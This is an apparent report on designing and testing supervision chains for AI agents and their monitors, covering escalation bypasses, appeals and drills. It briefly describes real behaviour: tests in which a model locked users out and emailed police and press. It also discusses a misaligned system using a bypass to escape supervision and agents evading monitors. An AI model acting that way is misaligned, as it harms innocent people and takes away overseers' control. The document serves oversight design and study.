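The first argument against letting an AI system take a report higher is that the report may be false, like the tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. With many agents, even a low error rate produces many false reports. If the invented company's agents wrongly contacted an outside authority in one of every 100,000 sessions, then at a million sessions a day they would send about 10 false reports daily, or 3,650 a year.

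People can also trigger reports on purpose. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that gave the model access to a computer, instructions to take initiative and apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. The model sometimes locked users out or emailed the press and law enforcement. The wrongdoing was invented, so the tests suggest that someone could get an innocent person reported by planting convincing files.

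A deeper objection is that an AI system allowed to bypass its overseer whenever it judges that overseer to be corrupt can choose who oversees it. A misaligned system could use that permission to escape supervision, and an attacker could try to persuade a well-behaved system that its overseers had been compromised.

However, without a bypass, one bad supervisor can block every report that has to go through them. In the *Columbia* case, one manager could end several people's requests in a morning. A dishonest supervisor could block a monitor's alerts even more easily, because a monitor, unlike an employee, can't raise a concern informally with another department. The invented company gives a rough idea of what a second route could achieve. Its responders dismiss about 97 alerts a day, of which 1.6 are real. Suppose the AI investigator may contest each dismissal once, and does so for half of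 the real cases and 5% of the false ones. Suppose also that an independent reviewer recognises 80% of the real cases and can stop a session without anyone else's approval.

| Responders | Contested cases per day | Harmful sessions acted on without the route | With the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work as before | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| Dismiss everything | 9 | 0 | 3.2 |

The route helps only modestly when responders are competent, but it still catches about a third of the harmful sessions when responders fail completely. The percentages are guesses. The investigator may also be least sure about the same cases that confuse people, and so contest fewer of the cases it should.

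The company can resolve much of the disagreement by deciding in advance where reports go. A false report takes perhaps an hour of an independent colleague's time, but it can harm an innocent person if it goes to the police. The monitor should therefore be able to report past a responder to someone else inside the company, but a person should decide whether to send anything outside. This doesn't solve the problem of dishonest leaders who also control the independent colleague. Outside auditors with access to the monitor's reports would help, as would employees who can read them and are free to contact a regulator.

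### Choosing the rules

The invented company could use one office for both kinds of report. The time limits are examples.

| | Employee or contractor | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | Any safety concern, without proof | A dismissed or unanswered alert, or a change that weakens monitoring |
| Who receives it | An independent safety officer, or a board member if the report concerns that officer | The same officer, at an address the monitor can't change |
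| First response | One working day, or one hour if a dangerous system is running | One hour for serious alerts, one working day for the rest |
| Full answer | Within 21 working days, with reasons | A written reason in the case file |
| Protection | Anonymity and a ban on retaliation | The team under review can't change the monitor or delete its reports |
| Going outside the company | The employee decides | The safety officer decides |

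Whoever receives these reports should answer to the board, have a separate budget and have no responsibility for the schedule. A separate title is not enough, as the example of NASA's safety officials shows. The receiver also needs the power to pause a system while looking into a report, since otherwise they would have to ask permission from the managers the report was meant to bypass. These pauses mean research teams will sometimes lose time to a concern that turns out to be wrong.

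A duty to reply matters because silence discourages the next report. *Columbia*'s engineers heard about a refusal but never learned that it was partly an answer to someone else's request, so they didn't know that managers had never considered the reasons for their own request. Replying to a monitor is also useful, even though the program may not remember the case. If the reason is in the file, the next investigator can see whether a similar case deserves the same answer, and an auditor can see who keeps dismissing alerts.

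A team tired of a monitor's interruptions could retaliate by raising its reporting threshold, rewriting its instructions or retraining it to object less. Some of these changes are legitimate, because a monitor that contests too many cases wastes people's time. The safety officer should decide whether to approve each change, and should test afterwards whether the monitor still reports planted cases.

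Limits on an AI system's reports should cover what they contain as well as where they go. The monitor could send the marked transcript and logs, like any other layer, but no customer data unrelated to the case and no instructions for the receiver to carry out. Limiting the monitor to one report per dismissal prevents it from repeating itself, but doesn't stop an attacker from triggering hundreds of separate cases. A daily cap would limit the number of reports, but the attacker could use up the cap to block a real warning. It is safer to let all the reports arrive, sort them by severity, and treat a sudden flood as an incident itself.

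## Giving affected people an appeal

A bypass channel can't correct a mistake that nobody inside the chain has noticed. Suppose a monitor flags a teacher's account because the teacher's computer security lessons contain attack code, and the responder agrees and suspends the account. Only the teacher knows what the code was for, and an appeal lets them explain this to people in the chain.

People outside the chain may also notice harm that no monitor flagged. If the people affected reported one in five of the harmful sessions that the invented company's AI reviewer misses, the company would learn of one every five days, compared with one about every 20 days from rereading 5% of the unflagged traffic. One in five is a guess and may be much too high, since victims often can't tell that an AI agent was involved. A good appeal route covers these reports too, because they contest a decision to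 do nothing.

### Martha's Rule

In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle and developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a London hospital. Her parents told staff several times that they were worried, but the staff did not move her to intensive care in time. A coroner ruled the next year that she would probably have survived if they had. Her parents campaigned for families to have a route around the treating team, and hospitals in England began introducing Martha's Rule in 2024. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) lists its three parts:

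- Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answer in a structured way.
- Staff who think a patient is deteriorating, and that nobody is responding, can ask a different team for a review at any time.
- Patients, families and carers can call for the same review, and hospitals advertise the route.

Patients and families raise concerns through an appeal rather than the bypass channel that staff use. The daily question helps people who don't know they can appeal. Between June 2025 and March 2026, it prompted 448 calls about acute deterioration (a rapid worsening of the patient's condition), and 80% led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

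According to *Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, the reviewer should be a suitably skilled clinician from outside the treating team, such as a member of a rapid response team. The reviewer assesses the patient or quickly finds the right specialist, and the caller should get a clear explanation of the outcome. Callers can't insist on a particular test or treatment.

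The firm also gives NHS England's latest figures, for September 2024 to July 2026. Hospitals recorded 19,177 calls, 5,660 of them about acute deterioration. Among the deterioration calls, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 to another change in treatment, so roughly one in six of all calls changed the care of a deteriorating patient.

More detailed data, up to March 2026, show who made the calls. Acute deterioration was the concern in 60% of staff calls, 29% of family calls and 20% of patient calls. But families called far more often, so they made 2,814 of the deterioration calls, compared with 1,153 by staff. A manager who judged callers by these percentages alone might close the route that finds the most cases.

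Hospitals already had something like a monitor, the early warning score, which combines measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score would not have triggered escalation. Hospitals then transferred the patient or changed the treatment in 1,248 of those cases.

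This is good evidence that appeals bring in cases a monitor misses, but weaker evidence that they save lives. Some of the patients might have received the same treatment a few hours later without a call, and the data include no comparison group. NHS England advises caution in interpreting them. Luck's *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule* seems to base its headline on a count of 534 transfers and similar interventions, which may not all have saved a life. A national evaluation is under way, and NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* still lists the effect on deterioration as an unanswered question.

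The workload seems manageable so far. Hospitals took a record 1,678 calls in July 2026, an average of fewer than eight for each of the 221 sites, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand 'life-saving' Martha's Rule to all A&Es* (2026). But many calls fall outside the rule's purpose. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse who handles the calls describes growing numbers of complaints and questions about waiting times, and asks for separate routes for them. Of the calls up to March that did not concern acute deterioration, 37% raised another clinical concern, such as a medication problem, and another 37% raised a communication problem. An AI developer should expect a similar mixture and will need someone to redirect the cases that belong elsewhere.

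### How the Digital Services Act handles complaints

Online platforms decide far more cases than hospitals do, many of them automatically. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two stages of appeal, one inside the platform and one outside it. Small companies are largely exempt.

1. The platform restricts a post or an account and must normally tell the user why.
2. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.
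3. The platform must handle the complaint promptly and reverse its decision if the complaint has sufficient grounds. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which can't rest on automation alone.
4. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body that covers it. These bodies must be independent of the platforms, and users pay nothing or a nominal fee.
5. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex disputes. The platform must engage in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind it. The user can still go to court.

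In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed about 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed about 30% of them, according to European Commission figures reported in Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Far fewer disputes go to the certified bodies outside the platforms. These bodies examined just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of them, according to Stieffatre's *In Europe DSA has been used past 2 years to challenge 50*.

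One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, has grown quickly. Its first *Transparency Report* (2025) lists just over 1,500 decisions up to August 2025. RTÉ reports that in the year to March 2026 the centre received 24,000 disputes, more than 12,000 of them within its scope, and decided over 10,000. In that year it reviewed about 1,400 decisions by platforms to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026).

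| Who reviewed the decisions | Period | Decisions reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves | First two years of the Act | 165 million | About 30% |
| Certified bodies (Facebook, Instagram, TikTok) | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all decisions | November 2024–August 2025 | Over 1,500 | More than 75% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, reported hate speech left up | April 2025–March 2026 | 1,400 | 70% |

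### The Meta Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created and funds a separate body called the Oversight Board. The board chooses which appeals to hear. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but not its recommendations about Meta's rules.

According to its annual reports, the board received almost 1.3 million appeals in 2022 and issued 12 decisions, or roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. In 2023 it received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, or roughly one for every 8,000. Part of the increase in decisions came from short "summary decisions", which deal with cases where Meta has already admitted its mistake.

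With odds like these, a user can't count on the board to correct a mistake. The board is more useful for examining a rule that affects many people. An AI developer could set up a similar panel for difficult policy questions, but it would still need an ordinary appeal for everyone else.

### Rights against decisions made with AI

The Digital Services Act's appeal rules apply to online platforms, so they may not cover a company that only sells access to an AI model. Three other provisions of EU law can help someone affected by an AI system's decision.

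| Provision | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | If a contract or consent allows the company to make a purely automated decision with serious effects, the person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | Decisions in which a human plays a real part; any requirement that the reviewer be independent |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it | Any duty to settle the complainant's own case; bad decisions that don't breach the Act |
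| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision significantly harms can ask the deployer to explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Any duty to reconsider; systems outside most of the Act's list of high-risk uses |

Only Article 22 comes close to giving people an appeal. The SCHUFA ruling narrows its first gap, since a score can count as the decision when the person who signs off relies on it heavily. Someone could use an explanation under Article 86 to prepare a challenge, but would need another law or the company's own procedure to bring it. The right to an explanation may also have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

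### How appeals fail

An appeal may return to the person who made the decision, or to a colleague with the same manager and the same habits. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act permits this, since it requires qualified staff but doesn't exclude those who made the original decision. Internal review can still do a lot of good, as the platforms' nearly 50 million reversals suggest, and is probably the fastest way to correct a slip. It is less suited to mistakes that follow from how the company interprets its rules.

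Independent reviewers have the opposite difficulty, because they depend on the company for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe complains that in most account suspension cases, platforms don't provide the content it needs for an independent review. YouTube provided none during the centre's first reporting period, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). When a platform sends nothing, the centre often rules for the user. This gives platforms some reason to cooperate, but nobody finds out whether the suspension was justified.

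A reviewer inside a company can lack evidence even when the files are available. The teacher's appeal might arrive with a one-line summary such as "user requested working attack code". That summary is accurate but leaves out the lesson plan, so the second reviewer will probably agree with the first.

People also can't contest a decision they don't know about. A company might quietly give a flagged customer a weaker model, and the customer would notice only worse answers. Outsiders know even less, as when Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in from OpenAI's email. Companies have reason to keep some details secret, because telling an attacker exactly which message raised the alarm makes the next attack easier. They can still tell the person that they made a decision and give a general reason, while the reviewer sees the details.

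Even an open and well-advertised route may go unused. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people, in which 32% had heard of Martha's Rule and people with higher education were four times as likely to know about it as others. It also describes an evaluation at three hospital sites, which found barriers for isolated people, people with cognitive impairments and people who have difficulty with the language, among others. Yet patients from the most deprived group accounted for 26.1% of deterioration calls, compared with 14.5% for the least deprived. Low awareness has not entirely kept poorer patients from calling, though they may also need the rule more often. The evaluation also found that hospitals should do more to tell callers what happened after their call.

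Finally, a successful appeal may leave the cause of the mistake in place. If the company restores the teacher's account but doesn't correct the monitor, the same lessons can trigger another suspension, and other teachers will have to appeal one by one. The company should correct the monitor and reverse earlier suspensions with the same cause, including those nobody contested.

### What a reversal rate measures

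A reversal rate of 52% or 70% covers only the decisions people chose to contest, and someone with a good case is more likely to make the effort, so the rate does not show what share of all decisions are wrong. As an example, two invented companies each suspend 10,000 accounts. Of the suspensions that people appeal, reviewers at both companies reverse 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverse 10% of the right ones.

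| | Company A, easy appeal | Company B, difficult appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions | 500 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against wrong suspensions | 200 (40% of them) | 100 (5% of them) |
| Appeals against right suspensions | 190 (2% of them) | 160 (2% of them) |
| Reversals | 180 + 19 = 199 | 90 + 16 = 106 |
| Reversal rate | 199 of 390, or 51% | 106 of 260, or 41% |
| Wrong suspensions still in force | 320 | 1,910 |

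Company B makes four times as many mistakes but has the lower reversal rate, because few of the people it wrongly suspends get through its appeal process. An executive at Company A could lower its rate by making appeals harder, but more people would stay wrongly suspended. Company A's more open process also restores 19 accounts that the company was right to suspend.

Default rulings distort the rate further. Suppose a dispute body hears 100 cases and receives evidence in only half of them. If it reverses half of the decisions with evidence and all of those without it, its reversal rate is 75%. Such rulings may explain some of the difference between the rates in the earlier table. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because the first decisions may have been good or the reviewers may approve whatever they see.

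If most reversals are correct, they give a rough minimum for the error rate. Company A reversed 199 of 10,000 suspensions, which puts the minimum at about 2%, well below the true rate of 5%. To get a closer estimate, the company would have to review a random sample of all its suspensions, including those nobody contested.

### A checklist for an appeal

This list is for a company whose AI systems or monitors make decisions about people. The time limits are only examples.

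1. The company tells the person that it has made a decision, gives the main reason and explains how to appeal.
2. People who aren't customers can appeal too, and anyone can contest a failure to act.
3. Appealing is free and takes a few minutes. The person doesn't have to prove the mistake or understand how the AI system works.
4. The reviewer took no part in the first decision and doesn't report to whoever made it.
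5. The reviewer reads the person's account and the original transcript and logs before seeing the first verdict.
6. The reviewer can change the outcome without asking anyone, whether that means restoring an account or stopping an agent.
7. Someone answers within an hour if an agent may still be causing harm, and within five working days otherwise. If the company misses the deadline on a suspension, it restores the account unless a named manager records why that would be dangerous.
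8. The person receives the result with reasons, and the address of an outside body if one covers the dispute.
9. After each reversal, the person responsible for the layer that made the mistake looks for other cases with the same cause.
10. The company publishes the number of decisions, appeals and reversals, and counts separately the cases it reversed only because a deadline passed or evidence was missing.

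## Testing whether the chain works

Appeals reveal a mistake only when someone suffers from it and decides to complain. Most failures give no sign that anything is wrong, so a company also has to look for them itself. If a monitor skips a tenth of the traffic, or a page goes to a former employee's phone, the people higher up just receive fewer alerts.

Four tests cover different parts of the chain, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

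| Test | What it checks | Work for the invented company | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Whether the first monitor lets harmful sessions through | About 50,000 extra AI reviews a day | Harm that the second monitor also misreads |
| Planted cases | Whether a monitor or a person recognises a harmful session | Ten a day take the responders 1 hour 40 minutes | Kinds of harm that nobody thought to plant |
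| Unannounced drill | Whether an alert reaches someone who acts on it | Up to an hour for each person on the route | Failures at times or in conditions without a drill |
| Replay | Whether today's monitors would flag a past incident | Computing time | New kinds of incident, and mistakes by people |

### Rereading sessions that nobody flagged

The invented company's AI reviewer misses one harmful session a day. If the AI investigator rereads a random 5% of the unflagged sessions, much as OpenAI samples what its probes let through, it finds a missed session about every three weeks.

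After three months the company would have about four finds, which still allows only a rough estimate. Four finds would be consistent with the reviewer missing anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5 harmful sessions a day, a miss rate of 3% to 22%.

False alarms are a bigger problem. The investigator wrongly keeps 2% of the harmless sessions that the reviewer flags. At that rate, the audit would add nearly 1,000 false alarms a day, about nine times what the responders handle now. The rate should be much lower for ordinary sessions, but the company needs to measure it before sending the results to people.

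Sampling more heavily where harm is likely finds missed cases sooner. Suppose a tenth of the sessions had internet access and accounted for 80% of the missed harm. If the company used all 50,000 reviews on those sessions, it would find a case about every three days. But it would learn nothing about the other sessions, so it should also review a small random sample of all sessions.

The audit also underestimates the problem if the investigator shares the reviewer's blind spots. Having a person read part of the sample would not really solve this, because someone who read 50 random sessions a day would find a missed case about once in 55 years.

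An easier test is to compare the monitor's flags with problems that employees report independently. According to a discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents* on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that staff had reported, and more. One reader objected that this is a low bar because it doesn't test the monitor against an agent trying to avoid detection. The reply was that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and its written reasoning would probably reveal the plan. That may be true of current models, but it would need checking with each new one.

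### Planting cases among the real ones

Airports have mixed test cases with real ones for decades. *Threat image projection* is software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they see a threat, then get a message that it was fictional or that they missed one. Supervisors can therefore measure detection rates even for screeners who may never see a real bomb.

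More frequent targets may also make people search better. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and others later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep searching well when targets became rare again. But these were laboratory tasks, and it is much harder to show that planted images help screeners find more real weapons, because nobody knows how many get through.

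Measuring individual performance takes time. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends pooling results to get a large enough sample, using a large and representative library of threats, and allowing for the difficulty of each image. The invented company would face the same problem. If its responders recognise 240 of 300 planted cases in a month, their true rate is probably between 75% and 85%. But with five responders, each sees only 60 cases, and the margin for one person is about 10 percentage points either way, so a ranking after one month would mostly reflect luck.

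Planted images also test only one step. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who then searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back. Planted images can't reveal that kind of failure because it happens after the alert.

To test an AI chain, a company can put a made-up transcript in the responders' queue without running an agent, and it can give AI monitors thousands of such transcripts. Making the cases realistic is harder. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI warns that test environments that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI's researchers had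 expected. If monitors also behave differently when a case looks artificial, their score on planted cases could overstate or understate how well they handle real ones.

OpenAI also uses "auditor agents", which change tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. The company can then check whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour. These agents can produce cases that no person would have thought of, although they may share blind spots with the monitors they test.

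The team that builds a monitor should not be the only one choosing its test cases. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two sibling models, but OpenAI acknowledged optimising the monitoring instructions for Sol.

### Unannounced drills

In a drill, testers plant an alert and follow it up the supervision chain. The drill succeeds only if someone with the power to stop the session receives the alert in time and stops the session.

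A run of successes is weaker evidence than it appears. If each drill has a chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* drills in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results still allow at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 60 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, according to what statisticians call the *rule of three*. The invented company has 20 serious alerts a day, so it could be losing about one a day. One failure in the 60 drills would raise the upper limit to almost 8%.

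Reducing the limit to 1% takes 300 drills without a failure. At one a week, that is nearly six years, by which time most of the people and software will have changed. The company can test individual links far more often. Software can send responders hundreds of test pages that need only a tap, and the company can reserve full drills for nights, holidays and days when the head of safety is travelling. The rule also holds only if the drills resemble real alerts, so sixty successes on weekday afternoons are poor evidence that the chain will work at 4 a.m. on a Sunday.

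A full drill should end with a real stop order against a harmless job created for the purpose. In OpenAI's September case, the alert reached a person within minutes but the automatic stop didn't work. A drill that ended when someone answered the page would have missed that failure.

Drills can cause accidents. In January 2018 a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The recording included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill", and one officer sent a real warning to phones across the state. The US Federal Communications Commission's investigation found that the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had no procedure for one. An AI company can usually restart a job stopped by mistake, but it can't take back a call to the police, so the person running the drill should be able to intercept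 any message that would leave the company.

### Replaying past incidents

When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, its current monitors produced an alert more than 30 hours before the breach, which is useful evidence that they can detect that sequence of actions. OpenAI can also rerun the test after every update to check that a change meant to reduce false alarms hasn't made the monitors miss a case they used to catch.

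But the company already knew about this incident and had expanded its monitoring because of it, so the new monitors would have to be quite bad to miss it. Replaying one harmful case also can't measure the false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flagged everything would pass. And the recorded agents can't react to the new monitors, whereas live agents might change their methods.

In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to guard against "self-confirmation", and the same reasoning applies here. A better replay would use incidents that the monitoring team had never seen, chosen by someone else and mixed with harmless sessions. There may be plenty to choose from, since California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, including the Hugging Face break-in, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI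 safety agreement with four firms*. Even if all 80 were caught, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 4% by the rule of three, and that limit would apply only to the kinds of incidents that people eventually notice.

### What to measure at each link

Between tests, the company can learn a lot from records of ordinary alerts.

| Link | What to measure | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
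| Agents to AI reviewer | Share of sessions the reviewer actually read | The monitoring software may count only the sessions it received |
| AI investigator to responder | Time until a named person accepts the alert | An average leaves out alerts that nobody accepted |
| Responder's decision | Share of planted cases recognised | Responders may learn what planted cases look like |
| Responder to head of safety | Share of escalated alerts that reach someone who can stop the system | A delivery receipt doesn't show that anyone read the message |
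| Higher layer's decision | How often it overrules the layer below | A low rate can mean good work below or careless work above |
| Stop order | Time until the agent has stopped | The job may end while a script it started keeps running |

Time to acknowledgement is the easiest figure to get wrong, because an average of accepted alerts leaves out the ones nobody accepted. If responders accept 95 of 100 alerts within three minutes and never accept the other five, the average still looks excellent. The company should report the slowest cases and the unanswered alerts separately, and take its totals from the software that sent the alerts, because recipients can't count alerts that never reached them.

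The overrule rate is useful only when compared with an expected rate. A second person who rereads all the responders' dismissals and recognises half of the real alerts among them should overrule five or six dismissals a week. A week with none would be a reason to investigate, and planting a few wrong dismissals would show whether the second person is reading the files. Managers shouldn't set a target for this rate, because people could meet it by overruling weak cases at random.

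### Who checks the checkers

The person who runs these tests can also be careless or biased, and adding someone to check the tester only moves the problem up a level.

The regress is less of a problem than it sounds, because higher layers can check something smaller. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI system performs over time, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. In the invented company, a compliance officer would check that somebody ran the tests, that the results were genuine, and that the company repaired what had failed, rather than reread a million sessions. This still leaves someone at the top whom nobody checks.

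In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Johann Laux assumes that human overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies handle the same problem with officials by building distrust into their institutions instead of searching for people who deserve complete trust. Laux derives six principles from this approach: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

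In a supervision chain, these principles might mean that overseers give written reasons and serve limited terms, that several people make the most serious decisions together, and that no office both writes the rules and judges whether it followed them. People could challenge decisions before someone independent, and outsiders could see how the chain performs. Laux's argument is normative, so it doesn't establish how much each principle would help. Limited terms also remove experienced people, and group decisions can encourage members to leave the work to others. Group decisions are also slow, so they suit deciding whether to restart a large training run better than deciding whether to stop one agent at night.

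The other way out of the regress is to arrange the checks in a circle, so that every layer is checked by another. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), by the economist David Rahman, describes a small version. An employer wants a monitor to watch a worker, but can't see whether the monitor is paying attention. So the employer occasionally tells the worker in secret to shirk, and pays the monitor for reporting it. The monitor can't tell when the shirking was requested, and so has to keep watching. The worker tests the monitor while the monitor checks the worker, so no third layer is needed.

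Planted cases use the same idea. The invented company's safety officer could plant cases for the responders, an outside auditor could test the safety officer, and responders could tell the board if either ignored their warnings. A circle of checks is vulnerable to collusion. Rahman's scheme fails if the worker tips off the monitor, and colleagues who test each other may start to go easy on each other. If one chief executive controls everyone's budget, everyone in the circle may also stop raising problems at once. So at least one checker needs to be someone the company can't easily punish.

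### The outside checks of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. It is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. Technical and operational controls, including monitoring of models in training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems repaired.
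3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator, who checks the same controls.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor, and is responsible for seeing that the company fixes what they find.

The most useful feature is that the board committee receives two separate reports. Management would find it harder to hide a failed test if the auditor also knew about it. But the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or method, so each company can decide how thorough its audit will be.

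Illinois has gone further. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Akerman notes that the auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own published safety policies. A developer with a weak policy could therefore pass by following it, though the law does make it harder to publish an ambitious policy and ignore it.

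*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company for a time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to admit them, and Altman followed. On 16 November OpenAI named its first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessments bear on its supervision chain. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the monitors may have missed, and has a preliminary agreement to test the monitors again. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire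 will analyse the inner workings of models in training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

### Can outsiders do the job?

Outside evaluators may depend on the company they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture to be its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Even these nonprofits may need a company's goodwill. METR's *Featured Research* page acknowledges that developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models).

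The best evidence on this objection comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked by other inspectors. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Measuring smoke is simpler than judging an AI developer, but the remedy transfers easily. The Illinois law lets developers hire their own auditors, so those auditors have the same incentive as the ones under Gujarat's old system.

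Altman had promised outside researchers "employee-level" access, but many safety researchers think the November programme falls far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One critic told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessment teams.

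This matters for a supervision chain because the most important facts may be ones that people know but haven't written down. It would have been easier to learn about the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May by talking to them than by reading a monitor's records. But employees may hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

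The company replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo's terms offer some protection. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both companies dispute parts of the account. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, but a report is much more useful if readers know what the evaluators could not check.

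Outsiders may also lack the knowledge or time to judge what they see. Researchers told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results often don't predict how AI systems will behave outside the tests. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators had the same problem as the company's own supervisors.

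An auditor can discover that a monitor never read a session without being able to predict the model's behaviour. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of them. Drills are even less demanding, since choosing the date, planting the alert and timing the stop take little knowledge of AI. If the auditor doesn't tell management in advance, the company also loses its easiest way to pass, which is to prepare for the drill.
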